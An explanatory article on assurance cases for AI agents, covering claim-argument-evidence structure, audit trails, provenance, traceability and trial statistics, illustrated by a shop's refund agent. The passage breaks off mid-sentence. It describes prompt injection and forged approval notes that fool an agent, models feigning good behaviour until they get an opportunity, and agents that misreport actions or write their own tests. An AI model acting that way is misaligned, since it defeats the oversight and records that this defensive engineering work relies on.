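# Assurance cases for AI agents: evidence, audit trails, provenance, and tracing risks to tests

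## What are assurance cases, audit trails and provenance records?

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is acceptable safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case. Assurance cases can also address other properties, such as fairness in AI systems, which the UK Information Commissioner's Office covers in *Argument-based assurance cases*. Safety cases developed in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, and since 2024 AI developers and government researchers have been adapting them to AI.

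An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or paying out money. An assurance case for an agent has to cover what the agent does as well as what it writes, and much of the evidence comes from records of its runs. Audit trails and provenance records let someone other than the developer check that evidence.

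### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is an assertion about the system. Evidence is the observations and documents used to support it, such as test results, design reviews and operating records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, described the three together as a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. He specified "acceptably" because nobody can reach absolute safety, and a particular context because almost anything is dangerous if people misuse it. Kelly gives the example of a house-brick.

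Kelly reviewed a number of real safety cases and repeatedly found that they contained hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but hardly explained how this evidence supported the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) also regard the argument as the weak point in assurance for AI agents. Testers gather evidence from one version of a system, under certain conditions, at sampled points and with chosen measures. The results apply to the system in use only as far as each of these matches real operation. The argument has to justify that match, and without a sound argument, passed tests only appear to support the claim.

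Writing the argument down can expose gaps that are hard to see in a list of evidence. John Rushby tried this in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) with DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, which list objectives without stating the argument behind them. He examined the claim that a program's high-level requirements correctly represent the requirements of the wider aircraft system. For the claim to hold, the high-level requirements must include everything in the system requirements and nothing that the system requirements do not call for. The title of one objective seemed to cover the second condition, but its explanatory text described tracing in the opposite direction, which would leave half of the claim without support.

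Suppose a shop lets a customer-service agent issue refunds up to a set limit. (The AI developer Anthropic uses a similar agent for a sample test in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.) The model cannot access the payment system directly. It writes a request, which the harness either carries out or refuses. The harness is the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces limits. A claim tree for this agent could run as follows.

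- Top claim: in the shop's support chat, no customer gets more than the limit from the agent for one order.
- Argument: an excess could leave the shop as one large refund, as several smaller refunds on the same order, or by some route other than the refund tool. There are no other possibilities, so closing all three is enough.
  - Subclaim: the harness refuses any single refund above the limit. Evidence: tests that send such requests straight to the harness.
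  - Subclaim: the agent does not split an excessive refund into smaller ones. Evidence: trial conversations in which simulated customers press for exactly that, checked against the payment records.
  - Subclaim: the agent has no other tool that gives customers money. Evidence: the list of tools and permissions in the live configuration.

Now suppose a colleague notices that the agent can also issue gift vouchers. The list of tools was accurate, but whoever read it did not think of a voucher as money. The colleague has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or an item of evidence. The documents in the file are all still true, but the third subclaim no longer follows from them.

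Rushby gives each step of such an argument the logical form

$$p_1 \land p_2 \land \dots \land p_n \Rightarrow c$$

where the $p$'s are subclaims or items of evidence and $c$ is the claim they support. The premises are joined by "and", so a single bad one is enough to break the step. In a deductive step, true premises guarantee the conclusion. In an inductive step they make it likely. The top step of the refund tree is deductive, because the three routes exhaust the possibilities, but the step from trial conversations to the second subclaim is inductive, since the trials are only a sample of what customers might say. Most real cases contain inductive steps, and Rushby found no generally agreed way of judging how strong they are.

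Engineers usually draw these trees in one of two notations. Researchers at York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, maintains the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). GSN draws claims ("goals") as rectangles, the reasoning that links them ("strategies") as parallelograms, and pointers to evidence ("solutions") as circles. It also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. In the refund tree, the split into three routes would be a strategy and each test report would be a solution. The plain claim tree above is in effect a simplified version of GSN, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*.

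The other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the safety consultancy Adelard. Its diagrams are much like GSN's, but with different shapes and reversed arrows. According to Rushby, the two differ mainly in emphasis, with CAE users writing out the justification for each step, sometimes at length, and GSN users relying more on the diagram to present the argument. Neither notation guarantees that an argument is sound, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of what it documents.

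### From reactors to AI models

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for reactor designs in the late 1950s, after the 1957 Windscale accident, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. Site licences under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 still require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, expects a clear trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence" (*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022).

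Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. A British government committee under Lord Robens argued in 1972 that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant killed 28 people in 1974. It was followed by the dioxin release at Seveso in Italy and, in 1988, the loss of the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167. The Piper Alpha inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the adoption of safety cases.

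That figure is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of safety cases from everything else that changed after Piper Alpha. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) work in the York group that helped develop the method. In *Safety Cases*, they report finding little serious research into whether safety cases are worth the effort compared with other safety work. The existing evidence is largely interviews, literature reviews and project reports that they call "little more than detailed anecdotes".

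The early nuclear cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor type that relied on computers for functions including emergency shutdown. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the existing kind of case, so they added a requirement for an explicit argument explaining how the evidence met the goals. These arguments acquired a formal structure during the 1990s, and "assurance case" later became the general term for arguments about properties other than safety.

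The best-known failure of the method is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, described in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* how the aircraft's original manufacturers had produced the safety case under contract. The crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Its writers had left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that destroyed XV230.

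Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", meaning documents that declare a system safe and replace the work of making it safe. He thought the writers of many military safety cases had assumed the system was safe and then looked for support. Auditors seldom corrected them because they checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the case was sound. He had also seen GSN charts that were yards long, and thought their complexity gave false comfort. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them but make them shorter and write them in-house with the people who operate the equipment.

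AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces this work to two papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, that proposed safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute started a research agenda on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

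Both founding papers cited the use of safety cases in older industries to justify borrowing them for AI. Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, reply that this justification holds only if AI developers borrow the methods along with the name. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and maintain it until the system retires. AI safety cases have mostly been about whether to release a finished model, and the argument tends to be that testers found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. They also found a published template in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

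The missing argument is a clear defect, and Kelly had found the same one in industrial cases two decades earlier. The appeal to industrial practice is harder to weigh, because the 2020 paper, which Habli also co-wrote, found so little research on whether that practice works. Departing from it therefore doesn't by itself prove that the AI version is worse.

### Traces, audit trails and provenance

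It is harder to define what an assurance case covers when the subject is an agent. Richard and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (the model together with its tools, memory and control loop) and the deployed system, which includes other agents and the people who work with them. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another. For example, two shops could use the same model, one with a harness that checks refund amounts and the other with a harness that checks nothing.

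The basic record of an agent's behaviour is the trace, or transcript, which lists each step of one run, including the inputs, tool calls, tool results and the model's replies. Even a complete trace may not show what happened in the world. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with a message that the flight is booked. The flight is booked only if the airline's database contains a reservation, so a tester has to check the database too.

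An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events kept so that someone else can later reconstruct and check what happened. Developers often keep traces for their own debugging and can delete them once they have fixed the bug, but an audit trail has to last until an outsider needs it. It also has to include events that don't belong to any single run, such as a manager raising the refund limit or an engineer replacing the model. Its keepers can make later edits detectable by using a hash chain, a log in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it.

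Provenance is a record of the inputs, processes and people that produced an item, such as a test result or a single action by an agent. For a test result, the provenance includes the model version, the harness and the test that produced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a run as a graph. Its nodes are items such as documents, memory items and tool calls, and its links record how they are related. The approach draws on PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing how people and processes produce data.

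Wang and colleagues insist on distinguishing what influences an agent's action from what supports it. Suppose a customer falsely writes that a supervisor has approved a second refund, and the agent pays it. The message caused the payment but did not justify it. A log of the order of the agent's steps would show the cause. To judge the justification, a reviewer would also need to know what evidence of approval the agent had and whether that evidence was reliable.

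### Three separate questions about a record

Someone who receives a test report on the refund agent needs to answer three questions, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its result is used to claim. If every simulated customer asked once and accepted a refusal, testers learn little from the trials about whether the agent would split a refund under pressure, however carefully they recorded them. To check validity, a reviewer needs traceability, the ability to follow links from a risk to the tests that bear on it, and back. The reviewer also needs the metric, the quantity the test reports, and the threshold, the value at which a decision changes.

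A log can be inaccurate because somebody edited it or because the logging software stored a false statement, such as an agent's message that it had refused a refund when the payment had gone through. A hash chain helps detect edits, but only a comparison with the payment system would reveal the false message. An attestation is a signed statement that a specific event took place, such as a test run on a given model version, and it adds someone who vouches for the record. These protections still seem rare. Wang and colleagues surveyed 71 works related to agent tracing and found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces.

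Even a well-designed and honestly recorded test may not apply to the system now in service, because it may have run on last month's model or on a harness with a stricter limit. Version numbers help in checking this, but they aren't enough for an agent with memory. As Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that retains information between sessions can differ from the one tested a week earlier, even if nobody has announced a change.

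## What must an assurance case for an AI agent show?

In the refund example, the top claim was that no customer gets more than the limit from the agent for one order in the shop's support chat. A reviewer would struggle to check it. The claim leaves open which version of the agent it covers, what else that agent can do and how long the claim holds. "No customer" is also a promise that no finite number of trials could support. A claim that someone could check would be longer, for example:

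> Release 14 of the refund agent (model M in harness H) can look up orders and issue refunds, and has no other way to give customers money. It answers customers' questions about their own orders in the shop's English-language chat. Staff must approve a second refund on any order. From January to March, the probability that the agent pays anyone more than the limit for one order is below 1 in 1,000.

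The longer claim specifies the versions of the model and harness, the tools and permissions, the tasks, the operating conditions, the human oversight and the level of risk the shop accepts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through physical hardware, similarly ties every claim to a particular configuration, physical body, environment and authority structure, and to particular tasks and evidence.

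### What the top claim has to pin down

When a model only answers questions, its version number largely identifies the system. An agent's behaviour also depends on its prompts, tools, memory and harness, any of which can change while the model stays the same. Richard and colleagues cite two 2026 evaluations of multi-agent systems in which the choice of software framework affected performance about as much as the choice of model. The model can also change without the deploying company's knowledge. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a supplier can update its model without notifying the companies that build on it.

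A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage through a person who acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes, so its tools and permissions limit the damage it can do. Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of claim about such limits. A control-based claim relies on something outside the model, such as a harness that runs only approved tools. An intrinsic claim relies on the model's own behaviour, such as a trained tendency to refuse. The two need different evidence because testers can inspect and attack an external mechanism but can only sample the model's behaviour. In the refund case, the harness's cap on single refunds is a control, while the agent's reluctance to split a large refund into smaller ones is intrinsic. The shop could replace that reluctance with a control by making the harness apply the cap to the total refunded on an order.

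Naming the task also does less to limit an agent, because the agent receives a goal and chooses the steps. Richard and colleagues suggest trusting an agent only for a specified role under stated assumptions. They borrow the idea from self-driving cars, whose developers declare which road types, weather and speeds the car is designed for. The comparison is limited because developers can list road types in advance, while an enemy deliberately changes a battlefield. A shop falls between the two, since most customers are ordinary but a few try to trick the agent.

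Operating conditions include everything the agent might read. A plain question-answering model receives only a prompt, but an agent also fetches documents and tool results during its run, and an attacker can hide instructions in them (indirect prompt injection). The conditions should also have an end date. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a "deployment window" for which the case holds, and extending it requires a fresh assessment.

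An agent may act before anyone reviews what it is doing, whereas a person can reject a chatbot's answer before it has any effect. A claim about human oversight of an agent therefore has to specify who can step in, with what information and how much time. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical military system that continuously proposes new assignments for units while an officer approves them. Approval rates would rise if the system became more reliable, but also if the officer stopped paying attention, so the researchers recommend recording what operators reject and why. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) uses the term "liability sink" for a person who formally approves an agent's actions, and takes the blame for them, without being able to understand or challenge them.

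Finally, the claim needs a level of accepted risk and a unit for it. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the whole deployment window, and recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes. For an agent that runs thousands of times, a risk per run and a risk per window are very different numbers. If each run has probability $p$ of an overpayment and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in $n$ runs is

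$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 10,000 conversations in the quarter, a 1 in 10,000 risk per conversation gives a 63% chance of at least one overpayment. To keep the quarterly risk below 1 in 1,000, the shop would need a risk per conversation of about 1 in 10 million. Trial conversations can't realistically demonstrate a rate that low, which is another reason to rely on the harness. Real conversations are also not independent, because a trick that works for one customer can spread to others.

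### How test evidence has to match the agent in use

Even a precise claim needs evidence that matches it. Richard and colleagues ask for a match in four respects: the article tested, the conditions, the points sampled and the measures. They study military command and control, where software agents might maintain a shared picture of events, draft plans or propose where to send forces. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced a network of agents for this kind of work and promised rigorous testing. To find the assumptions behind such testing, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They identified eight assumptions and argue that agents weaken all of them.

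An agent's memory can make it differ from the version that was tested. In one scenario, an agent keeps track of ships and aircraft for a naval group and passes its record from one watch to the next. The record includes the agent's own inferences, without distinguishing them from observations. Those inferences influence its later behaviour, and nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep it identical to the tested version, but would also remove the function the navy wanted.

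Testing components separately has a similar weakness, because safe results for each part don't establish that the whole is safe. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attacker deliberately chose the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often ordinary teams of agents fail.

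Testers can't easily hold conditions fixed when the agent selects its own inputs. The naval agent decides which sensors to query based on the gaps it perceives. If testers add radar interference and the agent responds by consulting different sources, they can't easily tell whether the interference or the change of sources caused any decline in its picture. Checking that inputs have the right format wouldn't help against prompt injection, because a malicious instruction can be well-formed text.

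Testers divide possible inputs into classes that should produce similar behaviour, then test one or two from each. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes two changes. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both fall into the class "reassign a unit", so a tester who samples only one of them could easily miss the dangerous one. A single run is also a poor sample of what the agent does in a given situation, because each step becomes input to the next and small differences grow. In one analysis they cite, the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

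The measures can fail even when everything else matches. A score based on the final result misses unsafe steps along the way, and the agent's output may not show why it acted. An agent that changes a commander's priorities may be responding to new intelligence or may have misread the commander's intent, and the new list would look the same in either case. Testers increasingly use another language model to judge the trace. In the first benchmark of such judges with expert annotations, none did well on every type of task. In another study that Richard and colleagues cite, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. The refund agent is easier to measure because the payment records show how much each customer received.

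Richard and colleagues inferred these weaknesses from descriptions of methods, most of which predate agents, and ran no experiments. Classified programmes may already address some of the weaknesses. The review therefore gives reasons to demand an argument for each correspondence, but it cannot show that any of them fails in a particular system. Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. Narrower claims remain possible, such as that software checks every high-consequence action against a rule before it happens, or that variation between runs stays within a declared range. Even these depend on methods that are often new and that nobody has validated for command and control.

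### What the case has to keep track of

According to Dykstra, a security researcher at the defence contractor RTX BBN Technologies, traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes managed by people. An agent can undermine all three assumptions if it modifies software, writes its own tests or summarises its own logs. He says an assurance case for an agent should track the following:

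- Delegated authority: what the agent may do, under what conditions and on whose behalf. When one agent delegates to another, the record should lead back to a human who authorised the work. Permissions should shrink when the evidence gets thinner.
- Generated evidence: which evidence the agent produced or selected itself. If a coding agent fixes a flaw and writes the tests that the fix passes, a reviewer also needs tests that it neither wrote nor edited. A second model with the same prompts and data adds little independence.
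- Changed assumptions: the conditions on which each claim depends, recorded next to the claim. A fix might be adequate only if all input passes through a certain filter, for instance.
- Remaining unknowns: a register of what nobody has tested or explained. Each entry needs an owner and should be able to trigger further tests or tighter permissions. An unknown that is tolerable during an emergency may be unacceptable a month later.
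- Invalidating events: updates, edited prompts, new permissions or missing logs that could make earlier evidence irrelevant.

If the shop gave its refund agent a new voucher tool in February, the claim that the agent has no other way to give customers money should lapse that day. Dykstra suggests that auditors make such changes on purpose and measure how long the affected claims take to come up for review, a delay he calls "invalidation latency". His paper is a conceptual framework, illustrated with examples but not tried out in an organisation, and he lists measurement among its open problems. A company could still try the proposed audit on an existing case.

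### The kinds of argument developers can use

Much of the vocabulary for AI safety arguments comes from Clymer and colleagues, who proposed four types of argument about catastrophic risks.

- Inability: the system could not cause the catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team, which plays the attacker, lists ways of causing it and designs simpler tasks that any system capable of them should be able to do. The system must fail these tasks even after training on them.
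- Control: the system might be capable of causing the catastrophe, but safeguards prevent it. The red team assumes that some models and users are trying their best to get round the safeguards.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended. Here developers have to deal with rare inputs that testing missed, and with the possibility that a model is behaving well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave.
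- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the system to be safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as AI systems became more powerful. None of the sixteen example arguments they examined got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

An inability argument is especially fragile for agents. A red team is unlikely to find the best possible harness for a task, so a model that fails the tests may succeed after someone writes better software around it. Clymer and colleagues therefore required developers to argue that their red team could keep up with real attackers. An inability argument may also be impossible because of the agent's purpose. A refund agent has to be able to issue refunds, so the shop can use only control arguments about the harness and trustworthiness arguments about the model.

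In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) thought that developers could already write rudimentary cases but that cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. They also called for research on when and how to update a case after release. Soon afterwards, in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed an inability argument for cyberattacks. Their template divides the claim that a model lacks unacceptable offensive capabilities into subclaims, which developers support with capability tests, so a case built on it holds only while models keep failing those tests. Feakins and colleagues criticised this template for a missing argument.

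By 2026 researchers were proposing more general templates. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, including some on conventional systems, and classified the claims, arguments and evidence in them. The types of argument include those based on what a system can do, layers of safeguards, comparison with another system, estimated risk, the causes of failure and compliance with a standard, and developers can combine them. The shop might argue by comparison that the agent overpays no more often than its human staff, but it would need to know how often the staff overpay and whether that rate is acceptable.

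The studies Lee and colleagues reviewed often compared a system with a baseline without establishing that the baseline was safe or setting a threshold. Many also didn't report how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was, and at most 10% linked claims to monitoring of the system in use. The proposed templates therefore have places for the comparator or threshold, the quality criteria for evidence, and the changes that should trigger a new assessment. This makes omissions easier to notice, but someone still has to judge whether the completed argument is sound.

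### The dispute over safety cases

In their critique of AI safety cases, safety engineers Feakins and colleagues argue that a case should record risk management throughout a system's life. Engineers start by listing hazards, which are potential sources of harm. They remove the hazards they can through design and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. They then document the remaining risk, and a named owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. The team keeps a log of hazards throughout.

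An early hazard list for the refund agent would probably include split refunds, so the engineers could build a harness that totals them. If the shop started its case the week before launch, it would be more likely to test whether the agent splits refunds and argue from the results. Both cases could support the same top claim, but the one based on a design change would be much stronger.

Feakins and colleagues also object to restricting safety cases to catastrophes, for which Clymer and colleagues give the examples of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much damage. Most commercial agents will never come close to causing such harm, but a company still needs to know whether they are acceptable.

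Some of the criticism is too strong. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure mode and effects analysis, an established engineering method for working out how parts can fail and what happens when they do. They ask developers to specify unacceptable outcomes near the start, and Feakins and colleagues accept that the "threat models" used in AI safety are similar to hazardous events. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that auditors keep checking after release whether a case holds, and revoke approval if new evidence invalidates it.

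However, the framework from Clymer and colleagues starts late, because it focuses on deployment decisions. They mention only that developers could adapt it to decisions about continuing training. The safety engineers' point about development still holds, especially for agents, because developers can remove many hazards when they choose an agent's tools, permissions and harness. Few studies link claims to monitoring, which also suggests that continued checking is uncommon in the wider literature, despite what Clymer and colleagues recommended.

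The engineering approach has its own difficulties with extreme risks. Feakins and colleagues concede that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They turn to a British principle that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop adding safeguards when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the harm is infinite, no cost looks disproportionate. The principle is much easier to apply to an agent whose worst failure can be given a monetary value.

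Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a 2025 essay for Redwood Research, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development. In their view, his objection applies to cases that merely confirm a decision, which safety engineers have criticised for years.

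This reply addresses late evidence but not the writers' motives. If a company can release an agent only after concluding that it is safe, the people writing its case have a reason to reach that conclusion, however early they start. The Nimrod inquiry found that writers had assumed safety even in an industry with long experience of safety cases. Collecting evidence without an argument is not a good alternative, because it would bring back the unexplained results that Kelly found in industrial cases.

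One way to guard against wishful thinking is to write a risk report, such as those Anthropic now publishes, which can explain its reasoning and still conclude that the risk is too high. Clymer and colleagues proposed that reviewers read a "risk case" against the system alongside the safety case for it, as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that an opposing case would fail to expose wishful thinking. For the refund agent, the shop could give a second team the same records and ask it to find a way to get a refund above the limit.

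## How is a risk traced to a test, a metric and a threshold?

The refund agent can cost the shop money without exceeding the limit. A customer who has missed the deadline for returns might write that a supervisor agreed to an exception, and the agent might accept the claim. The harness then pays the refund because the amount is below the limit. A lower limit wouldn't help much, because whether someone is entitled to a refund often depends on what they say about the goods. For this risk the shop relies partly on the agent's judgement, so the shop needs to know how often that judgement fails and how much failure is acceptable.

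### From a harm to a decision

Getting from "the agent might be too generous" to a number that changes a decision takes seven steps.

1. Name the harm and its pathway. "Financial loss" is too vague to test. The harm here is an unauthorised refund, meaning one paid to a customer who isn't entitled to it under the shop's returns policy. The pathway runs from a false statement by the customer, through the agent accepting it and writing a refund request, to the harness approving the amount. Each link is a place to test or to add a control.
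2. State a claim that would rule out the harm or bound it. The shop can't promise that the agent will never believe a lie, so it sets a bound: on ordinary requests, the agent pays unauthorised refunds less than 0.1% of the time. If the shop now receives 10,000 refund requests a month, it is accepting up to ten such refunds a month on average.
3. Choose an observable property. In a live chat, nobody may know whether the customer is telling the truth. In a test the shop can decide this beforehand by writing both the order record and the customer's story. Testers then look for a payment in the payment system.
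4. Design the test. The claim is about ordinary requests, so testers draw a random sample of past requests, rebuild them as simulated customers and run the current release against a copy of the shop's systems.
5. Define the metric. The shop divides the number of unauthorised refunds by the number of all requests. The choice of denominator matters. If 5% of requests come from customers who aren't entitled to a refund, then 0.1% of all requests equals 2% of those customers' requests. Two reports could give these two figures for the same agent.
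6. Set the threshold, and the decision it triggers, before testing. The shop might decide that the agent can pay refunds alone if the test supports a rate below 0.1%, and that staff must otherwise approve each one. Someone who sets the threshold afterwards can choose one that the result happens to meet. (The EU's AI Act also calls for metrics defined in advance when developers test high-risk systems.)
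7. Record the links in both directions. The entry for the risk points to the claim, test, metric, threshold and latest result, so a reviewer can spot a risk that has no test. The entry for the test points back to every claim that relies on it. If the shop extends its return deadline, some of the simulated customers become entitled to refunds, and the backward links show which claims need new evidence.

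All of this assumes that simulated customers behave enough like real ones for the result to carry over, which is a matter of validity.

### How many clean trials are enough?

The shop needs an upper bound on the true rate of unauthorised refunds, because a low observed rate doesn't establish a low true rate. An agent with a true rate of 2% would still make no unauthorised refunds in 100 trials about 13% of the time.

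Let $p$ be the true probability of an unauthorised refund on a request. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a bound of 0.1%, the shop needs about 3,000 clean trials (2,995 by the exact formula). If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean run that long would happen at most 5% of the time.

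*A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) recommends reporting rates from agent runs with a confidence interval and suggests two ways to calculate it. One is the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives a two-sided 95% interval with an upper end of about $3.7/n$ after zero failures in $n$ runs, instead of $3/n$. Either bound is defensible, but the shop should choose one before it sees the results.

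Three thousand trials is the minimum, and a good agent could easily fail a test of that size. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half of what the shop tolerates, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. After one failure, the shop would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same bound, and after two, about 6,300. A larger test that allows for a few failures therefore gives a good agent a better chance of passing, provided that the shop fixes the test's size in advance. Repeating the smaller test until the agent passes is not a substitute, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% passes about one batch in twenty and would have a better than even chance of passing at least one of 14 fresh batches.

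The trials also have to be independent. Paduraru and colleagues propose running each task several times, because an agent can respond differently to the same input. New scenarios usually provide more evidence than repeats, though. Suppose testers write 300 customer scenarios and run each ten times. If the agent nearly always reacts to a given scenario in the same way, they learn little more from the 3,000 runs than they would from 300. The bound would then be close to 1%, ten times what the shop tolerates.

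The shop can save effort by testing only requests from customers who aren't entitled to a refund, since only those can go wrong. About 150 of 3,000 randomly chosen requests would be of this kind. The shop could run 150 varied cases and require that none ends in an unauthorised refund, which bounds the failure rate among such customers at 2% and the overall rate at 0.1%. The overall bound holds only if these customers still make 5% of requests. If word spread that the agent was generous and their share doubled, the agent would make twice as many unauthorised refunds, even though its failure rate among them hadn't changed.

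### When an attacker chooses the requests

The $3/n$ bound applies to requests that arrive in the same way as the trials did. An attacker chooses requests because they work.

Suppose a forged supervisor's note in one format always fools the agent, and ordinary customers send something like it once in 100,000 requests. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 97% chance of containing no such note. The note causes failures in only 0.001% of ordinary requests, a hundredth of the shop's limit, so the claim about ordinary requests can be true. Then somebody discovers the note and posts it online. If 50 of the next month's 10,000 requests use it, the agent pays 50 unauthorised refunds, a rate of 0.5%. More random testing would have been an inefficient way to find the problem, because testers would have needed about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the note at least once.

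Testers therefore have to go looking for such inputs. Paduraru and colleagues keep three kinds of run apart: nominal runs with unmodified inputs, runs in which testers inject faults such as a timeout, and adversarial runs in which testers or software search for a change that makes the agent break a rule. They write the search as

$$\delta^\star \in \arg\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{cost}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to the run breaking a rule},$$

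where $\Delta$ is a set of permitted changes, such as inserting a misleading note or returning outdated data. The cost rises with the amount of text changed, the number of faults and their size. Plotting the success rate against the search budget shows how quickly the agent deteriorates as the search gets stronger.

These results can't be interpreted like those of random trials. One successful trick refutes a claim that no customer can fool the agent, but a failed search shows only that these searchers found nothing with this budget and these permitted changes. No bound like $3/n$ covers what a more inventive attacker would find. To address attackers, the shop is better off making a claim about a control. For example, it could have the harness pay an exceptional refund only if the staff system contains a matching approval. Testers could then send forged approvals straight to the harness,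 and it would matter much less whether the agent can be fooled.

### A guardrail for Microsoft 365 Copilot

Real systems have many risks and many tests, so somebody has to decide how to combine the results. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) works through the example of a fictitious professional services firm with 2,000 staff. The firm is trying out Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, and has built an agent called PolicyHelper. Because the firm is fictitious, the scores illustrate the method and do not measure how secure Copilot is.

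The example starts from the third guardrail in Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which is to protect AI systems and manage the quality and provenance of data. The board turns this into a claim that Copilot and PolicyHelper "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". One branch of the claim covers the files the agent reads, where the risk (R1) is a leak of sensitive data. The other covers its interaction with users, where the risk (R2) is prompt injection and other abuse. Lupo and colleagues give the branches weights of 0.60 and 0.40 and attach seven tests to them. The last two columns of the table follow from the published weights and scores.

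| Test | What it checks | Weight in branch | Score | Share of total | Total if the test scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (R1) | Files carry sensitivity labels | 0.35 | 0.78 | 21% | 65% |
| T2 (R1) | A policy blocks Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 0.35 | 0.85 | 21% | 64% |
| T3 (R1) | The audit log captures Copilot interactions | 0.20 | 0.95 | 12% | 70% |
| T4 (R1) | Controls on unapproved AI apps are active | 0.10 | 0.90 | 6% | 76% |
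| T5 (R2) | Automated attacks fail to manipulate the agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 20% | 68% |
| T6 (R2) | Runtime protection against abusive prompts is active | 0.30 | 0.80 | 12% | 72% |
| T7 (R2) | Users need multifactor login and a compliant device | 0.20 | 0.90 | 8% | 75% |

Each branch's score is the weighted sum of its tests, and the total is the weighted sum of the branches:

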